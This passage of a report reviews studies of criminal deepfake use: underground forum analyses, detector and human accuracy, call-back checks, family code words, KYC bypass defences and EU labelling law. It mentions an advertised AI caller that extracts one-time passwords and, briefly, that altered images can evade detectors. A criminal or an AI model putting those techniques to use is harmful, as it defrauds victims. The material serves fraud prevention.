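Hughes and colleagues, from the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde, ran a keyword search on a database of more than 100 million posts from the criminal underground. The search found 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025. The researchers used software to sort the threads by topic and analysed 3,203 by hand.

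They found little successful use of AI. Coding assistants mostly saved time for people who could already program, while beginners were better off with ready-made scripts. AI was more useful in low-profit schemes that criminals had already automated, such as spam websites, social media bots and some romance scams. In the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, a summary of the study, experts call this "an evolution rather than a revolution". Sancho and Ciancaglini had worded their third rule almost identically two years earlier.

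Most of this evidence is about chatbots and coding tools, not deepfakes. Forum users who mentioned using voice cloning or deepfake video to deceive people were mostly discussing news reports. Some talked about using fake images and video to verify accounts. Those running romance and sexual scams often discussed cloned voices but disagreed about how well they worked. Talk of deepfakes in commercial fraud was largely speculative. Hughes and colleagues think such fraud may be confined to more professional groups, about which they have little data. Their search terms also included "AI", "GPT" and "generative" but not "deepfake" or "face swap", so the search could have missed threads that used only those last two terms.

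They found a forum user who, in the second quarter of 2023, was offering to make fake nudes for $1 each, or $75 for 90. About a year later, TrendAI reported that proper criminal deepfake services had only recently appeared. The trade in fake nudes, at least, seems to have started earlier and at much lower prices.

Dupont and colleagues did a smaller study, of 163 threads containing 2,264 messages from 21 forums. They selected these from the 12,707 threads returned by a search for discussions of the malicious use of AI between January and July 2025. They concluded that criminal use of AI was still at the stage of "experimental curiosity". Forum users thought AI was more promising for scams and social engineering (manipulating people into helping an attacker) than for writing malware. One seller advertised an automated caller that would talk to victims "exactly like a real person" and could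 ask them for the one-time passwords that protect bank accounts.

This study contains even less about deepfakes. The researchers excluded threads about pornography and intimate images made without consent, which removes one of the main criminal uses. Of the 27 malicious AI products they counted in the conversations, only DeepfakeSoft and DeepFaceLive have names that suggest deepfakes, and each came up no more than twice. DeepFaceLive is one of the open-source programs that the January 2025 seller used, so one of the two is a general-purpose tool.

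The security industry has published similar findings, although it has a commercial interest in making the threat sound large. Sophos' *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)* revisited forums the company had first studied in 2023 and found that many criminals were still sceptical, though attitudes had shifted slightly. According to Help Net Security's *Malicious actors’ GenAI use has yet to match the hype*, the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose members share data on attacks, concluded that AI let criminals produce convincing deepfakes faster but had not completely transformed the threat.

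None of these studies measures how many criminals use deepfakes successfully. But Hughes and colleagues argue that when criminals find a technique that works, guides and services for it normally start to appear on the forums. They found almost no discussion of using AI agents to run the logistics of a criminal business, and took this as a sign that few people were doing it. Sancho and his co-authors have found guides and services for getting deepfakes past KYC checks in every year from 2024, when they first saw them, to the end of 2025. Such guides are imperfect evidence, since people also sell guides to things that don't work. One forum user remarked that some of those who fail at online moneymaking "become gurus and pretend they're successful". Even so, if deepfakes have become routine anywhere in the criminal underground, it is probably in KYC bypass.

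## What does he advise, and does the advice work?

Sancho and his co-authors write much more about what criminals do with deepfakes than about how to stop them. Their advice is spread over a few paragraphs in several publications, and they have four groups in mind:

- Businesses should teach staff about social engineering, review how they authenticate people and requests, and consider detection software, according to Trend Micro's July 2025 press release.
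- Makers of synthetic-media tools should verify their users, ask for a reason when someone uses another person's likeness, filter requests and mark the output as AI-made. TrendAI also wants them to block output that breaks their own rules and to keep server logs as evidence.
- AI companies should treat criminal use as a "core product risk" and not as a few edge cases, Ciancaglini and Sancho write in the January 2026 review. They want regulation as well as better engineering.
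- The public should treat content as possibly fake until something shows that it is authentic.

An employee would not learn from this advice what to do when the chief executive calls to ask for a transfer. The January 2026 review calls for "verification processes" but doesn't describe one. Sancho is no more specific in his interview with Techzine, where he argues that organisations must assume criminals will target and can deceive them. The article adds that no security training can prepare people to recognise every future deception. That partly conflicts with the press release, which puts training first, though training could still teach staff what to do when they can't tell whether a request is genuine.

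Other people at the company have given more practical advice. Trend Micro (2025) urges consumers to check a message through a second channel. Its *How to protect yourself from deepfakes* suggests asking a caller something only the real person would know, or mentioning an event that never happened and seeing how they react. In *Deepfake video calls*, Murphy recommends that businesses' security teams work with the finance department.

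The advice to tool makers can work only where there is a company to follow it. Ciancaglini and Sancho point out that when malware gets its code from a commercial AI model, the provider can cut off the malware's access, which is "effectively a kill switch". A voice cloning service can also close a fraudster's account. Nobody can cut off access to a free program on the fraudster's own computer, and criminals on the forums mostly named programs of this kind.

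### Can people recognise a fake?

People can tell fake speech from real better than chance, but not reliably enough to protect a bank account. For *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) ran an online game in which 1,768 people listened to English clips and judged whether each was real. About half were real, and the rest came from 138 speech systems. Players caught 71.2% of the fakes but accepted only 64.1% of the real clips. They had the most trouble with fakes from commercial services such as ElevenLabs, catching 61.3% of them.

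In a similar game in 2021, players scored about 73% on both real and fake clips. Müller and Choong conclude that people are no worse at hearing artificial speech but have become more suspicious of real speech. Suspicion is probably only part of the explanation, because more suspicious players should also catch more fakes, and players in the newer game caught slightly fewer. People seem to have become worse at telling the two apart. The newer game also used more recent collections of real recordings, which may account for some of the drop.

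Practice helped a little. Players got 67% right in their first five rounds and 71% after more than 15. They stopped improving after about 20, although the game showed them the correct answer every time. The players who kept going may also have been better to begin with.

Results for faces are worse. Müller and Choong cite a meta-analysis of 56 studies with 86,155 participants, in which people were right 55.5% of the time across all kinds of deepfake. They did best on audio, at 62%.

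### Can software recognise a fake?

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on media that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024. The researchers collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 88 websites, then traced originals and looked for signs of AI to decide which were fake. Open-source detectors that were nearly perfect on academic test sets did little better than guessing. Commercial detectors did much better, but none reached 90% accuracy, the researchers' lower estimate for a trained human analyst.

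| Best commercial detector for | Accuracy | Fakes caught | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 78% | 77% | 77% |
| Audio | 89% | 84% | 89% |
| Images | 82% | 71% | 99% |

This was a hard test, since people tend to submit media they can't judge themselves. The audio figures may still be too high, because when the researchers couldn't trace a recording, they called it fake only if at least two commercial detectors agreed, which favours commercial detectors.

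Later results are mixed. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) tuned a simple open-source detector to reach 81% on the benchmark's images, almost level with the best commercial product. By October 2026, 13 audio detectors had passed 95% on a public leaderboard, according to a blog post cited in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a paper about the top-ranked product. But *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a set of images that fool people and push leading detectors' performance towards chance. Criminals can also alter images to evade detection. *VendorBench-100* (2026) cites studies in which small, deliberate changes to an image defeated otherwise good detectors.

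Few of these tests resemble a scam call. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) classified 438 papers on deepfake detection from 2017 to 2025. Of the 389 on a specific threat, 71% were about face swaps and talking-head videos of public figures. Another 28.5% were about voices, but almost all of those analysed recordings after the event. Raza found no papers on warning a victim during a live call, though the search covered security conferences poorly and may have missed some.

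Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1 call in 10,000 is fake, and that a detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of real calls. In a million calls there are 100 fakes, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 real calls, so only about 0.9% of its alarms are true. Staff who get 105 false alarms for every true one will soon ignore them all. The detector would be more useful if the company ran it only on calls requesting payment to a new account. If, say, 1 in 100 of those were fake, about half of its alarms would be true.

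Trend Micro's Deepfake Inspector checks live video calls for face swapping. Sancho and Ciancaglini recommended it in their report of 30 July 2024, a day after Trend Micro's *How to protect from deepfakes* (2024) described it as newly launched. The 2025 TrendAI report says such tools are not foolproof but gives no accuracy figures for them. Chandra and colleagues tested detectors from seven companies, but Trend Micro was not one of them.

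The commercial interest aside, a face-swap detector is poorly suited to the threat Sancho ranks first, a cloned voice on the phone. It might not have helped much in the Hong Kong case either, if the police are right that the fraudster put fake voices over real footage.

### Call-back checks and code words

A company can stop a CEO fraud without anyone noticing the fake. A call-back check and a second approver would interrupt it like this:

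1. An "executive" writes to an employee about a confidential deal and then calls. The employee may believe every word.
2. The "executive" asks for a payment. The employee ends the call and phones the executive on a number from the company directory, never one supplied in the message or the call. The real executive knows nothing about the payment, so the employee doesn't make it.
3. If the employee skips that check and enters the payment, the payment system holds it until a second person approves it. That person wasn't on the call and sees only a large transfer to an unfamiliar account, which is a good reason to phone the executive.

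Corvus Insurance's *Keep it real* advises calling an established number even after a video conference with the chief financial officer. In the Hong Kong case, the employee checked with head office only after sending the money.

Either check can fail. The second approver is no help if he takes his colleague's word that the boss has agreed. An optional call-back depends on the employee having doubts, which criminals use urgency and authority to suppress, according to the security company Bitdefender. Requiring the call for every payment above a certain amount makes more sense, because an employee can then make it without accusing the boss of being a deepfake.

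According to the World Economic Forum's *Why detecting dangerous AI is key to keeping trust alive* (2025), a fraudster cloned the voice of Ferrari's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, including his southern Italian accent, and called another executive at the company. The call ended when the executive asked something only Vigna would know. The answer to such a question has to be something that isn't online, since Huq and Sancho showed how much AI can learn from a person's public posts. The trick of mentioning an invented event avoids this problem because there is nothing to look up.

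A family code word does the same job in a virtual kidnapping. The family agrees on a word and tells nobody else. When a crying "daughter" begs her parents to pay, they ask for the word, which the criminal can't get from a recording of her voice. If no answer comes, they call her on her usual number, or ask someone else to call while they keep the criminal talking. This step matters because a real hostage might be too frightened to remember the word.

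Official advice is similar. The FBI tells families to agree on a secret word or phrase, as quoted in Trustword's *The $25 million deepfake video call*, a product blog. The European Banking Authority's *Online financial frauds and scams in an AI world* (2026) also recommends a code word, as well as contacting relatives on a known number. SANS (2025), a security training organisation, recommends both. All of this is more specific than anything in Sancho's reports.

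The European Banking Authority also tells people to look for spelling mistakes, advice that Trend Micro's *AI Voice Cloning* (2026) calls "dangerously outdated". Trend Micro is right that good spelling no longer shows that a message is genuine, but bad spelling is still a reason to be suspicious.

There is little evidence on how much money these checks save. The Ferrari case is one success. The Star's *Scammers now using deepfake audio to impersonate CEOs in fraud attempts* already reported the call-back advice in 2020, after a fake voicemail from a chief executive. Losses to business email compromise still came to $3.04 billion in 2025, according to an FBI figure in Brandefense's *Deepfake video call wire fraud*. That figure includes frauds without deepfakes and doesn't show how many victims had a call-back rule or followed it. Brandefense, a security vendor, thinks such measures made criminals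 work harder for the same money but did not end the fraud.

The argument for call-backs rests mostly on logic. They don't depend on how good the fake is, because even a criminal with a perfect voice clone can't answer the real executive's phone without also taking over the number.

### What can banks add to a face match?

A bank has no trusted number for a customer it has never met, so it needs other defences against KYC bypass. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) recommends checking that the video comes from a real camera, not software imitating one. The bank can also ask the customer to make random movements or briefly change the light from the screen, since a live face swap may react late or wrongly. It can compare details of the device and connection, and send doubtful cases to a human reviewer. If the bank keeps the extra checks for doubtful cases, most honest customers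 won't have to go through them.

The Forum assessed 17 face-swapping tools and eight tools for replacing a camera's video. Only five of the 17 could swap faces live. Most of the eight seemed unable to defeat modern identity checks reliably, because they responded too slowly to prompts or left traces on the device. These findings are limited, since the Forum assessed the face-swapping tools from their documentation and websites, without testing them.

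Ciancaglini and Sancho are more pessimistic. They describe an arms race that "threatens to undermine the entire foundation" of online identity checks in banking. The Forum also expects the tools to improve, but its assessment suggests that a bank with up-to-date checks still had a considerable advantage over most of those tools.

### Watermarks, provenance data and labelling law

A watermark is a visible or hidden signal in the image, video or sound itself. Provenance data travels with the file and records how it was made. Under the C2PA standard, a digital signature lets software check who issued that record and whether anyone has altered the file since. Both watermarks and provenance data can show that a file came from an AI tool, and provenance data can also help show that a recording is genuine. But the lack of a watermark or provenance data proves very little, because plenty of genuine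 files don't have them.

TrendAI calls such marks one of the few reliable ways to distinguish real from fake, but also explains why they are often missing. Platforms frequently remove watermarks for paying customers, as FaceMagic does. Of the ten voice services in its survey, TrendAI mentions watermarking and C2PA for only one, Resemble AI. Open-source programs don't have to add a mark, and a user who can edit the code can remove one. On an ordinary phone call, the victim doesn't receive a file that could contain provenance data.

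Rijo (2026) reported in *Explaining deepfake* that since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required organisations that use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. The Act also requires makers of generative tools to add a machine-readable mark to their output. It makes no exception for paying customers, so a platform may remove its visible logo for subscribers but must keep the machine-readable mark.

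This could make fakes from commercial services easier to trace. It won't make a fraudster label his own deepfake, and it is hard to enforce against a free program he has already downloaded.

### Should people treat everything as fake?

TrendAI writes that people must accept that "all content could be fake by default", and that "trust but verify" may no longer be enough. In its "zero-trust" world, content is suspect until proven authentic. TrendAI acknowledges that, as a result, people will begin to dismiss genuine content and legitimate communication.

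Müller and Choong's results suggest that this is a real danger. Their players mistook 36% of real clips for fakes, up from 27% in 2021, but caught no more of the fakes. Outside the game, far fewer than half of calls are fake, so most of that suspicion would fall on honest callers. If a parent hangs up on a child who is really in trouble, the child could come to harm.

The right amount of suspicion depends on where the content comes from. Hany Farid, an expert on digital manipulation, estimates that half of the content widely viewed online is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026). If he is even roughly right, it is sensible to disbelieve a video in which a celebrity recommends a cryptocurrency, and the viewer loses almost nothing by doing so. But calls that seem to come from a boss or a daughter are nearly always genuine. For these,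 it is better to judge the request than the voice, and to call back whenever the caller asks for money, a password or access to an account.
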